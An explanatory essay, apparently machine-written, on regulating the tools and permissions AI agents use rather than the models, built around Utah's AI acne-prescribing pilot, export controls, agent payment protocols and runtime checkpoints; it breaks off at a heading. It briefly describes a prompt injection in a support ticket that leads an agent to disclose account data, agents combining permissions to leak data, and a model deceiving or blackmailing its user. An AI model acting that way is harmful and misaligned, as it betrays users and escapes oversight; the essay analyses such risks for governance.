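# Regulating the Tools an AI Can Use Instead of the AI Model

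## What an AI system needs before it can act

An AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output, usually text. The output has no effect outside the computer until a person or another system acts on it. Before a model can pay a bill, order DNA or steer a vehicle, someone has to connect it to a bank account, a supplier or a motor. Companies now sell these connected systems as agents, which take a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests, and a customer service agent changes bookings.

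To prevent harm from AI systems, some people want the law to control what they can reach (the account, the laboratory, the machine) and to leave the model alone. Others want the law to control who may hold the model's weights, whether its developer may release it, and who may use it. The choice determines which firms must comply and how much protection remains once a dangerous model is in the wrong hands.

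A pilot scheme in Utah is small enough to show all the parts an AI system needs before it can act. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health, a company that offers medical care through an app, announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), a Utah resident aged 18 or over downloads the app, proves their identity, consents, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. Nolla calls this the first time a US state regulator has let an AI issue initial prescriptions. Utah's earlier prescribing pilots covered only refills of drugs that a doctor had already ordered.

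### Capability, affordance and permission

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, provide useful terms for analysing such a scheme. They write about loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but the terms apply equally well to acne cream.

A *capability* is what an AI system can do under ideal conditions, with enough resources and users who know how to get the best out of it. Stix and colleagues distinguish this from a propensity, which is what the system tends to do in ordinary use. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity in the system's surroundings through which it can affect the world. They take the term from an earlier Apollo paper by Sharkey and colleagues. According to that paper's summary on Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, internet access is one example, and affordances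 determine which capabilities a system can exercise at a given moment. A *permission* is what the system has authority to do with an affordance.

Two social media cases from Stix and colleagues show the difference between an affordance and a permission. In one, an AI system can reach a site and read the posts on it but has no permission to publish. In the other, the system has permission to publish but no connection to the site. Neither system can post anything. To act, a system therefore needs both an affordance and a permission, as well as the capability to do the task, which here means being able to write a post.

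In Utah, the capability is assessing acne from photographs and answers and matching it with a treatment. The affordance is the channel that carries prescriptions to a pharmacy. The permission is the authority to use that channel for certain drugs and patients. If the state closed the channel, the same model could still assess acne and name a treatment, but its output would be advice that the patient would have to take to a doctor.

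An AI system's advice can also do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can cause severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy, because the people carry out the actions themselves. Even a chatbot with no tools can advise someone who can spend money, make phone calls and do physical work. Taking away a model's tools limits what the model can do directly, but it limits what a person can do with the model's help only if the person also needs a tool that someone controls.

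The line between an affordance and a permission is less clear than the social media example suggests. Stix and colleagues describe a permission both as an authorisation and as something that developers enable, but an agent may be able to do things it isn't authorised to do. One operator might give an agent a login that can publish posts and instruct it not to publish. Another might give it a login that can only read. Neither agent is authorised to publish, but the first is prevented from doing so only if the model follows its instruction, while the site will refuse a post from the second whatever the model outputs. A regulator who asks only what an AI system "may" do would miss this difference.

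Permissions also vary greatly in how much they allow. Permission to run any code on a machine, another case in the Apollo report, includes thousands of narrower permissions, and the person in charge may never learn which of them the system used. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to grant only the affordances and permissions a task requires, though they expect commercial pressure and more capable systems to lead deployers to grant more.

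### How an output becomes an action

An AI model acts on the world through ordinary software, which *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the harness. The model outputs a request, such as an order to send a prescription to a pharmacy. The harness checks the request against its rules, then blocks it, holds it for a person to approve, or passes it on with the credential (a password or digital key) that the outside service requires. The model then receives the result as new input and produces its next request.

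The harness around the model determines which tools it can use and with which credentials, so two firms can run identical weights and end up with systems that can access and do very different things. Shi and DiFranzo warn anyone who tests only the model that it may do well on every benchmark while the firm that deploys it grants credentials too broadly.

For physical actions, the chain ends in an actuator, such as a motor, valve or robot arm, which turns a signal into movement or another physical change. The AI in the Utah pilot controls no actuators. A pharmacist reads the order and takes the tube off the shelf. In the state's refill pilots, at least, the pharmacist may send an AI-generated order to a physician instead of filling it, a chance for human review that a dispensing robot would remove.

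Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and most of the rest technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Forty made clear how the system reached its tools, and 37 made clear what records it kept of its actions. Only six made clear at what point a person or a rule could stop an action before it took effect. Four showed that whoever checked the result was independent of the system that produced it, and one showed how an affected person could challenge the result. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and firms may well have controls that they do not publish, so the counts measure only disclosure. Still, a regulator starting from public documents could list an agent's affordances fairly easily but would find it hard to establish its permissions.

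### Two meanings of "API access"

Much of the communication between programs runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. In debates about AI, "API access" can mean either access to a model through an API or the model's own access to other programs through their APIs.

The first is people's access to a model. A developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests through an API. Since customers never hold a copy, the developer can ask who they are, refuse a request, keep a log or close an account. This way of controlling the model doesn't work for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because a person with a copy doesn't need the developer's API.

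The second is a model's access to other services. Banks, email providers and shops run APIs so that other programs can send them requests, and an AI system with a key to one of these APIs has an affordance. Here the company running the service decides who gets access, and it can apply its rules without knowing which model is making the request.

An acne app might use one API to get assessments from a model its maker rents from a large developer, and another to send prescriptions to pharmacies. If the developer cuts off access, the app can no longer assess faces. If the pharmacies cut it off, the app can still assess faces but can only give advice. Once the maker switches to a downloaded model, the developer can no longer stop the app, but the pharmacies' control is unaffected. Much of the case for regulating tools rests on this difference, provided that the pharmacies check the prescriptions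 they receive.

### What Utah limits, and how the limits loosen

The pilot exists because Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, together with the agency that licenses a profession, can sign a contract that relaxes a state rule for one company for a limited time. Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months. The company may use the relief only for products and services in its approved proposal, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause.

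According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order oral drugs that act on the whole body, oral hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, the strong acne drug once sold as Accutane. Utah bars controlled substances from all its prescribing pilots. The system must block or pass to a human anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason not to take the drug. Utah wants fixed, rule-based software to enforce such limits, so that they do not depend on the model's judgement. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology, for *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), that the system can only select from treatment pathways approved in advance.

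Oversight then loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently review and approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human. (ASCO AI in Oncology reported daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, but the state gives the longer intervals, as does the company in a quote published by ABC News.) The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

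The affordance is the same in all three stages, but the permission changes. The largest change comes between the first and second stages, when the physician's review moves from before the act to after it. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checkpoint after a payment or message has gone out is too late for that act. A Nolla patient in the second stage may have used the cream for several days before a physician disagrees with the choice. In the third stage, as many as nine in ten prescriptions may go out without a physician ever seeing them. Utah accepts this for acne because a wrong cream does limited harm, most of which a doctor can correct. Under its stated rule, the office becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo. The Utah Medical Board has raised concerns about the supervision of the prescribing pilots.

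The state can also quickly tighten the permission again. Nolla must report a severe adverse event or a critical failure within 24 hours, and the report returns the system to full physician review. In another pilot, run by Doctronic, the AI may only renew existing prescriptions. The office removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from that pilot's permitted list without anyone having to retrain or recall a model.

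Capability still matters, since the 95% threshold tests how well the system performs and Utah uses the result to decide how much the system may do alone. Nolla says that licensed clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, which would narrowly exceed the threshold. But agreement with physicians doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, since physicians and a model can make the same mistake.

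In this scheme, every prescription goes out under the licence and national provider number of a human physician, who counts as the prescriber of record and answers for the order. The AI has no prescribing power of its own and acts through the physician's.

### Four things a law can regulate

A government worried about an AI that prescribes drugs could regulate the model, the company that builds it, how people use it, or the tools it can access.

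A rule about the model applies whether the model is used to treat acne or write poetry. It might require secure storage of the weights, or a safety test before a developer publishes them. Sharkey and colleagues count both measures as ways to constrain an AI system's affordances, which is a broader use of the word than most people would make. Securing the weights determines who can run the model at all, so it seems clearer to call that control of the model.

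Rules about the company, such as California's Senate Bill 53, give its managers duties. Under the bill, as Stix and colleagues describe it, developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should also assess and reduce the risk of losing control. As described, neither measure specifies which bank or laboratory an AI system may deal with.

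Regulation of use bases its rules on the task and its setting. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transcribes old documents for an army with one that works in the same army's targeting system. Both could use the same model, but hardly anyone would want the same rules for both. A 2025 Utah law regulates use in this way by requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limiting what they may do with personal information.

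A rule about tools binds whoever controls the tool. If the law forbids pharmacists to fill an order without a licensed prescriber's name, it stops every AI system that lacks one, including systems whose makers don't know the law exists. The pharmacist does not need to know that an AI was involved. Such rules can be much older than the technology they restrict, as the prescription requirement is.

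Real schemes combine the four. Utah's agreement names one company, defines one task and restricts which drugs are available to the system. It regulates the model itself mainly through the agreement rate. Federal law might add further requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review before it goes on the market. If it is, the software would need approval as a product, which comes closer to regulating the model than anything Utah has done. Gerke also asked whether an AI tool can lawfully prescribe at all, or whether only licensed human physicians can. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies to such questions that its agreements affect only state law and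 leave the FDA's powers intact, which is surely correct but doesn't answer Gerke's questions.

### How an export control works

Governments have tried for decades to control dangerous equipment by controlling its sale abroad, and their record is the best available guide to how a control on tools might fare. An export control begins with a control list, which sets out in law the items that nobody may export without a licence and describes them by technical features such as speed, precision or purity. Many are dual-use items, which have civilian as well as military or harmful uses. For example, a machine tool that cuts parts for pumps may also cut parts for missiles. A firm that wants to export a listed item applies to a government office and declares the item, the buyer and the purpose. Officials may then carry out an end-user check to establish who will have the item and what for, sometimes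 visiting the buyer's premises before or after delivery. They grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. A firm that exports without a licence, or lies to get one, risks fines, prison for its managers and the loss of its right to export.

Utah's pilot has the same parts on a smaller scale. The list of permitted drugs corresponds to the control list, and the agreement corresponds to the licence. The identity check and medical questionnaire establish who will receive the drug and why. A company that breaks the terms loses the relief and still faces the ordinary penalties. But Utah's list names the drugs the AI may prescribe and rules out all others, whereas an export control list names restricted items and generally leaves firms free to sell anything else, though governments keep some powers to stop a sale to a suspect buyer. Export officials therefore have to foresee dangerous items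 and describe them in advance, while Utah only has to describe a few safe ones.

The United States applies export controls to advanced AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run models. Chips are inputs to AI rather than tools that an AI uses to act on the world, such as a pharmacy or a robot arm. (Computing power can become an affordance, for example when an agent can open its own cloud accounts, but the chip rules target the people who build and run models.) The record of these controls is still evidence about regulating tools, because the official's task is similar. A chip is a small, valuable component with many legitimate buyers. It passes through resellers, and once it has crossed a border, someone has to find out from far away who has it. Keeping motors, drone parts or laboratory machines from dangerous users would involve the same work, with cheaper goods and many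 more manufacturers. Chips are easier to control in those respects but harder in another, because the foreign buyers include firms with the money and patience to get around the controls, and few people who want a robot arm for a bad purpose can match them.

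## The case for controlling tools, and the five conditions it depends on

To limit what AI models can do, a regulator has to decide which abilities are dangerous and at what level. In 2025, Stix and colleagues found little agreement on this among people who study loss of control. They compared two documents based on long consultations with experts, the International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice. Both list deception, AI research and a system's ability to copy itself and adapt without help. The report adds persuasion and hacking, among others. The code adds items such as seeking power, which describe how a system behaves rather than what it can do.

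Researchers also disagree about what these abilities consist of, for instance whether a system must be able to copy itself before "autonomous replication and adaptation" becomes a danger. Developers have set thresholds, but they measure different things. One of Anthropic's is met if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while one of Google DeepMind's is met if AI has greatly sped up progress in AI compared with the past. A regulator can't use either to determine when people would lose control. There is also no accepted way to judge two abilities that each fall below their threshold but may be dangerous together.

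Finding out what a system can reach is much easier. An operator can check today whether an agent has an email account or can open cloud accounts, without settling any of these disputes. Stix and colleagues want operators to work through every action an affordance would make possible, and to refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. They offer this as a complement to research on capabilities, and they doubt it will work against much more advanced systems.

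Their advice assumes that the operator wants the limits. A fraudster who runs an agent will give it every tool available, so any limit has to come from whoever holds what the agent needs, such as the bank or the laboratory supplier. Imposing legal duties on suppliers goes much further than advising careful operators, and the case for it draws on a second group of arguments, from people who want to regulate how AI is used.

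### The argument for regulating use

According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), certifying a model before release would require foreseeing every tool it might use, including ones that do not exist yet, and every setting it might work in. The commentary favours assessing systems continuously while they are in use, and treating AI much as the law treats people who drive, practise medicine or run critical infrastructure.

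Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, reach a similar view, drawing on law and computer science. One model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and the risks of these uses have little in common. A rule for the model itself can refer to little besides technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, and these are poor guides to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators trace the "risk chain", the steps that lead from an intention to a harm, and strengthen the barriers along it. In their example, a person who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, and the institutions that supply them can screen orders or ask for a licence.

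They would allow rules about the technology itself as a last resort, only if rules about use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the costs. They think catastrophic harm may meet that test because punishment afterwards comes too late.

Some advocates of regulating use add that nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so regulators should act where AI connects to users, money and infrastructure. An earlier defence of the position, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), starts by observing that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A developer who had to guarantee this for a model could do so only by keeping the model from the public and selling access to a narrow service.

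The best-funded version of this case comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Writing for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how hammers are made. Lawmakers likewise held websites and users accountable and did not regulate the internet's basic protocols. Perault expects rules on development to favour large companies over startups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance. Laws against fraud and discrimination already apply when the offender uses AI, though prosecutors may lack the training and money to enforce them.

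The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reported that a16z gave lawmakers a fuller plan in December 2025, the week after President Trump signed an executive order pressing states to drop their own AI rules. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* begins with punishing harmful uses, but it also proposes some oversight of models. A federal office would test for capabilities relevant to national security, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control, and developers of the more powerful base models would publish a short list of facts.

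The firm has money at stake because it invests in the startups that rules on development would burden, and the roadmap refers to "the founders we invest in". Its two founders gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from a small group of AI companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, at over $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections. The committee's early advantage did not last. By October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that it had taken no new donations in the previous quarter and that committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of funds.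 The firm's financial and political interests are a reason to want independent evidence for the claims about startups, though they do not refute the hammer argument.

The hammer argument is also weaker support for tool control than it first appears. A law against assault punishes the attacker afterwards. It deters people who expect to be caught and who care about prison, which may not include a terrorist, a gang in another country or an AI system acting without instructions. Tool control acts before the harm by keeping the hammer from the attacker, and it burdens every honest buyer of hammers. Someone can accept everything Perault writes about punishing misuse and still oppose licences for laboratory machines. Most US state bills already don't regulate the building of AI systems, according to the International Center for Law and Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, but that doesn't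 mean they control any tools.

### Regulating companies or inputs instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think that both models and uses are the wrong target for the most serious risks. They would instead regulate the few large companies (between five and ten in the United States) that build the most advanced systems. Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from publishing information about risky activities to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants. They take no position on how strict the duties should be.

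They object to rules about models because the models change too fast. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from "thinking" longer about each question, and a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. The smaller model would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Companies change more slowly than their products, and legislators can follow their spending more easily.

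Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about use miss dangers that arise before anyone uses the system. During training, a model may develop a tendency to deceive that its users can rarely detect or correct. If an AI system blackmails its own user, a duty on the user makes no sense. A foreign spy may also steal a valuable algorithm from a developer, or an employee may sabotage the developer's safety systems. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while a pill generally doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

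Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leading ones, because a rule for the biggest spenders would not reach the people using those models. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Controlling tools is meant to address this gap, since a supplier can refuse a customer without knowing whose model the customer runs.

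Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, would govern the inputs to AI, meaning the companies that build it and control over data, computing power and models. Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, had already argued for governing one such input, the specialised chips that developers need to train the most advanced models. Leicht objects that rules for products and outcomes are based on harms and leave out benefits. The general knowledge and skill in explaining that make a model a good tutor for a child also make it useful to a criminal, so a rule aimed only at crime will restrict both uses. As AI reaches more fields, people in each will ask for their own restrictions, which together may stifle the technology without anyone having chosen that.

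He also objects that some harms come from many small changes at once. No safety review of a single smartphone or app would have caught the effect that phones as a whole may have had on teenagers' mental health. Product rules also tend to miss systems that a developer uses only internally. In return for governing inputs, Leicht would tolerate some scams, job losses and crimes that become easier to commit.

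Tool control escapes part of this criticism. A bank's rule on large transfers doesn't involve grading an AI system as a product, and it doesn't affect the tutor. But Leicht's worry about a patchwork still applies, because banks, laboratories and robot makers would each get separate rules, drafted by people who see only the harms in their own field. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of theft and sabotage inside a developer are harder to answer, since no outside supplier could refuse anything. The rival approaches handle such dangers inside the large developers best. They are weakest against a stranger with a downloaded model, where controlling tools may work better, depending on the tool.

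### Five conditions

Governments already use written criteria to choose which goods to control. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use items, publish their criteria with the lists on the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. For tools that an AI system or its user might misuse, whether a control can prevent a given harm depends on five conditions.

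*Need* means that the harm, as people would carry it out today, requires the tool. Blackmail may require only a conversation with the victim. Wang and colleagues give the example of fake intimate images of real people, where the generator does the damage immediately, cheaply and on a large scale. Someone still has to share the picture, but almost any messaging app will do. When the harm lies in the model's output, controlling a tool achieves very little, and requiring a filter in the image generator, which is a rule about the technology, may do more.

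*Listing* means that the law can describe the tool without catching too much else. As an example of how badly this can go, Ball and Ramakrishnan cite House Bill 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on uses of AI. It required risk plans and impact assessments from companies whose AI systems made decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services, and it defined a decision so broadly that minor steps towards one counted too. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because it determined who saw the advertisement. Using a chatbot to draft the job description might also have counted.

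A rule that names a machine can be narrower than a rule about "decisions" if some feature sets the machine apart. The tools most useful to a harmful agent are often ones that everybody has, such as an internet connection or a computer that runs code, and no definition will separate the dangerous ones. If a rule is too narrow, however, people can avoid it by making small changes or using another method. Wang and colleagues recount that the European Union's rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers then used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to obtain commercially useful traits outside the rules, possibly at equal or greater risk. Makers of motors or laboratory machines could likewise adjust a specification to avoid a rule.

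*Checking* means the supplier can tell permitted users from forbidden ones, at a cost the sale can cover. A supplier usually sees a name, a payment and a stated purpose. If an agent works through an honest customer's account, all three are genuine and the agent passes the check. Leicht expects agents that serve many people at once, agents with instructions too vague to make them anyone's proxy, and agents that nobody directs. Asking who the customer is may not give the supplier a useful answer in these cases. The condition fails altogether for goods that people buy second-hand for cash.

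For controls to work, *leakage*, the amount of a controlled item that still reaches forbidden users, must be low relative to the amount needed to cause harm. If a supplier sells 100,000 units a year and keeps 99% of them from forbidden users, the remaining 1,000 won't help someone who needs 10,000 units, but they are far too many if the harm takes only one. Stock already in circulation when the law takes effect makes the problem worse. If people can copy the item, as they can a program or a digital key, one leak may be as harmful as a thousand.

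*No way round* means that neither the AI system nor its user can easily get the same result without the tool. This condition differs from need because it concerns what people would do once the control was in force. An agent that cannot obtain a robot may pay a person to do the job, and a buyer who cannot get a controlled part may use two ordinary ones instead. If the alternative is cheap and legal, the case for the control fails, because the control burdens honest users and barely delays anyone else.

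A control needs all five conditions, but most of them can be met partially. A control that people can sometimes evade may still add months to a harmful project, make it more expensive or leave records that help the police. Whether those benefits justify the control's drawbacks depends on how the routes it leaves open combine.

### Substitutes and items needed together

Suppose a person can do some harm by any one of k routes, for example by buying the same machine from any of k sellers, and a control blocks each route independently with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one route stays open is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 10% for one route, 27% for three, 41% for five and 65% for ten. To get back to 10% with five routes, the control's failure rate on each route would have to fall from one in ten to about one in fifty.

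Weak controls stop far more attempts when the harm requires several controlled items together. If a person needs three items, and the control on each blocks them half the time, their chance of getting all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the controls together stop seven attempts in eight.

Many real cases combine the two patterns. Suppose a harm needs three items, and each item is offered by five sellers who each block 90% of bad orders. A buyer who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting any given item and about a 7% chance of getting all three. These figures are for one attempt. Someone with a 12.5% chance per attempt who can start afresh each time has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Later attempts could be harder because a refusal may alert the police, but only if sellers report refusals and someone reads the reports.

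### When routes open and close together

Real routes are not independent. Several sellers may use the same screening software, so an order that gets past one seller's screening will get past the others'. A good forged identity works in many places, and a buyer with money and patience has a better chance on every route. In such cases, routes tend to be open or closed together.

Outcomes for different routes or items can also move in opposite directions. If inspectors have little time, a crackdown on one seller may leave another unwatched. The table keeps the chance for each route or item the same and changes only how they move together.

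| What the harm needs | Independent | Always open or closed together | Open together as rarely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three routes, each open 10% of the time | 27% | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five routes, each open 10% of the time | 41% | 10% | 50% |
| All of three items, each available 50% of the time | 12.5% | 50% | 0% |

When routes open and close together, substitutes are less dangerous than the simple formula suggests, because four extra sellers add no danger if they all make the same mistakes. For items needed together, the same dependence raises the danger, up to fourfold in the table. A regulator should therefore be wary of using one identity check to guard three such items, since a single forgery would defeat the protection on all of them. Separate checks that fail for different reasons protect better, even if each is no more reliable than the single check.

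The average can also hide how often the most dangerous attackers succeed. If half of all would-be attackers can get each of three items 90% of the time, and the other half only 10% of the time, the average chance for each item is still 50%. But 73% of the skilled half get all three, against 0.1% of the rest, so the overall success rate is 36.5%, nearly three times what it would be if the chances of getting each item were independent. When the items are substitutes, differences in skill lower the average, but the skilled attackers still get through.

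AI may also change the inputs to these calculations. Wang and colleagues describe three ways it could weaken the barriers along a risk chain. It could merge several steps into one, and if a harm then needs two of the controlled items instead of three, the chance of success doubles from 12.5% to 25%. It could find a method that uses materials anyone can buy, which would bypass the control however strong the other blocks are. Or it could cut the time and cost of each attempt, so that people try more often. Wang and colleagues still expect the physical barriers to biological weapons to hold if knowledge spreads widely, but think that controls on the knowledge itself are more vulnerable.

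## Online services and payments

Banks, email providers and online shops already decide which people and programs may use them, so a law that regulated AI agents through these services could build on existing checks. How well these checks work depends on what each service can see of the agent and its task.

### How an agent uses an outside service

Suppose a small firm runs an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. The agent needs the firm's customer database and email account, each run by a different outside company.

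The agent first needs a *credential*. Someone at the firm logs in to the email service and approves the connection. The service then issues a digital key with an expiry date and a list of permitted actions, which might include reading messages but not sending them. A law could require the service to find out who wants the key and whether an AI will use it. It could also forbid the firm from requesting more permissions than the task needs.

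The model then outputs a *request* to send a message. The harness, the software around the model, attaches the key and passes the request to the email service. Here the law could put duties on the firm that runs the harness or on the model's host, the company whose computers run the model. The host sees the model's output before the email service does.

Next, the email service runs a *permission check* to test whether the key is genuine and still valid, whether the list covers the action, and whether the customer has reached any limit. A duty on the service would apply at this step.

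If the request passes, the service carries out the *action* and records it in its *log*. A law could require a delay or a person's approval before certain actions, and set how long the service keeps the log and who may inspect it. The log entry shows which key was used for the request, but not which agent acted if several share the key. The harness can keep a fuller record, including what the model had read beforehand, but the firm controls that record and may not want anyone to see it.

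### Permitted actions that add up to a leak

If a firm's AI agent is allowed to both read the customer database and send email, it can email the customer list to a stranger. The database and the email service will each find that the agent had permission. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses this pair of actions to show the limits of permission lists. A list can block an action entirely, which the paper counts as genuine enforcement, but it rarely takes account of what the agent did before.

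A firm's agents can leak data without any bad intent by the firm. In one case, a support ticket contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and discloses account data. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In another, a bank's advisory agent has seen details of a pending deal and hands a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they can breach the information barrier between the two departments.

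Listing the bad combinations by hand soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 400 possible two-step sequences and 8,000 three-step sequences, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take thousands of steps on a task. They propose a checkpoint outside the agent. Before each action, the checkpoint would estimate the probability that the action breaks a policy, based on which agent is acting, what that agent has done so far, what it is about to do and the state of the organisation.

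A crude version would block all outgoing email once the agent had opened the customer database. That would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job of answering customers. A finer version might allow a message to the customer whose record the agent had just read and hold all other messages for a person to approve. But Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large number of agents will produce more requests than people can properly review, and that someone can steer an agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless. Their paper sets out a framework and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such a checkpoint would miss a leak or block legitimate work.

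Dangerous combinations of actions are hard to regulate because few parties see the whole sequence. The database company sees a query, and the email company sees a message. Unless one company runs both services, only the firm that operates the agent, or possibly the model's host, can connect the query to the message. A law that binds each service separately can reduce what an agent may do, but a duty to watch for dangerous combinations has to fall on the operator or the host.

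### What the service can enforce and what only the host can

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while people are using them. Major commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them in production. Those fifteen are ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium skill. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Controls on outside platforms can survive fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that can remove restrictions inside the model.

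This is good evidence for putting some duties on services. An email company can limit how many messages an account sends per hour or cancel its access key, and fine-tuning the model will not restore the key.

The host can do several things that a single service can't. It can see the model's requests to every service, so it could notice a database query followed by an email to a stranger. It may be able to read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan before any request goes out. It knows which model is running, whereas a service usually has to rely on what the caller tells it. It can also stop the model in the middle of a task. But monitoring on this scale intrudes on users' privacy, as Ansari points out. The host must also handle many small automated requests instead of a few large customers who book computers for months.

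None of this helps against a fraudster who runs an open-weight model and is therefore the host.

### From the user's instruction to the bank

Payment companies have gone further than most online services in adapting their checks to agents, partly because the old checks block legitimate ones. 3-D Secure, a system for checking online card payments, may compare up to 150 pieces of data, such as the buyer's device and location, to help determine whether the cardholder is present. An agent that works from a data centre and types nothing looks suspicious under these checks, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. The bank then asks for a code sent by text message, which the agent can't receive, and the sale fails. In Daly (2026), *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, Lev Brodsky, the chief technology officer of a payments firm, gave the example of a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud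 server, which looks like fraud but may be an agent's ordinary work.

The newer systems rely on proof of who the agent is, what it may spend and what the user agreed to, rather than on signs that a human is present. They come from competing companies and differ in detail, but a payment that used all of them would work roughly like this. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a replacement water filter for no more than $60.

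Before the agent can pay, its provider has to enrol the user's card. Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 require the provider to verify the user's identity and obtain consent first, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). (Chargeflow sells software for handling disputed charges.) The card network issues a token, a number that stands in for the real card number, and the payment instruction must carry an expiry date.

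Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two signed mandates. One records the user's instruction, including its limits, and the other lists the exact contents of the shopping cart. A digital signature is a code computed from a text with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the text. Hidden instructions on a shop page therefore can't raise the spending limit from $60 to $600 without invalidating the user's signature.

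When the agent reaches a shop, the shop runs a "know your agent" check, named after the "know your customer" rules that make banks identify their clients. Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, summed up the check as three questions in Gordon (2026), *‘Know your agent’*: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol gives the shop signed data to answer these questions: proof that the network has approved the agent, a link to the customer's profile and a coded summary of the payment details.

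The spending limit can be part of the payment token. Stripe and OpenAI have designed a token that works only at a single shop and for the total of a single cart, and the model never receives the card number. If someone tricks the agent into sending the token to another shop, that shop can't use it. According to FBT Gibbons, the Visa protocol rejects a payment outside the user's limits before it reaches authorisation.

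Finally, the shop's payment processor sends the charge through the card network to the user's bank, which approves or declines it. Visa requires the agent's provider to keep a confirmation of the order available for at least 120 days. But the bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains.

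### A purchase nobody asked for

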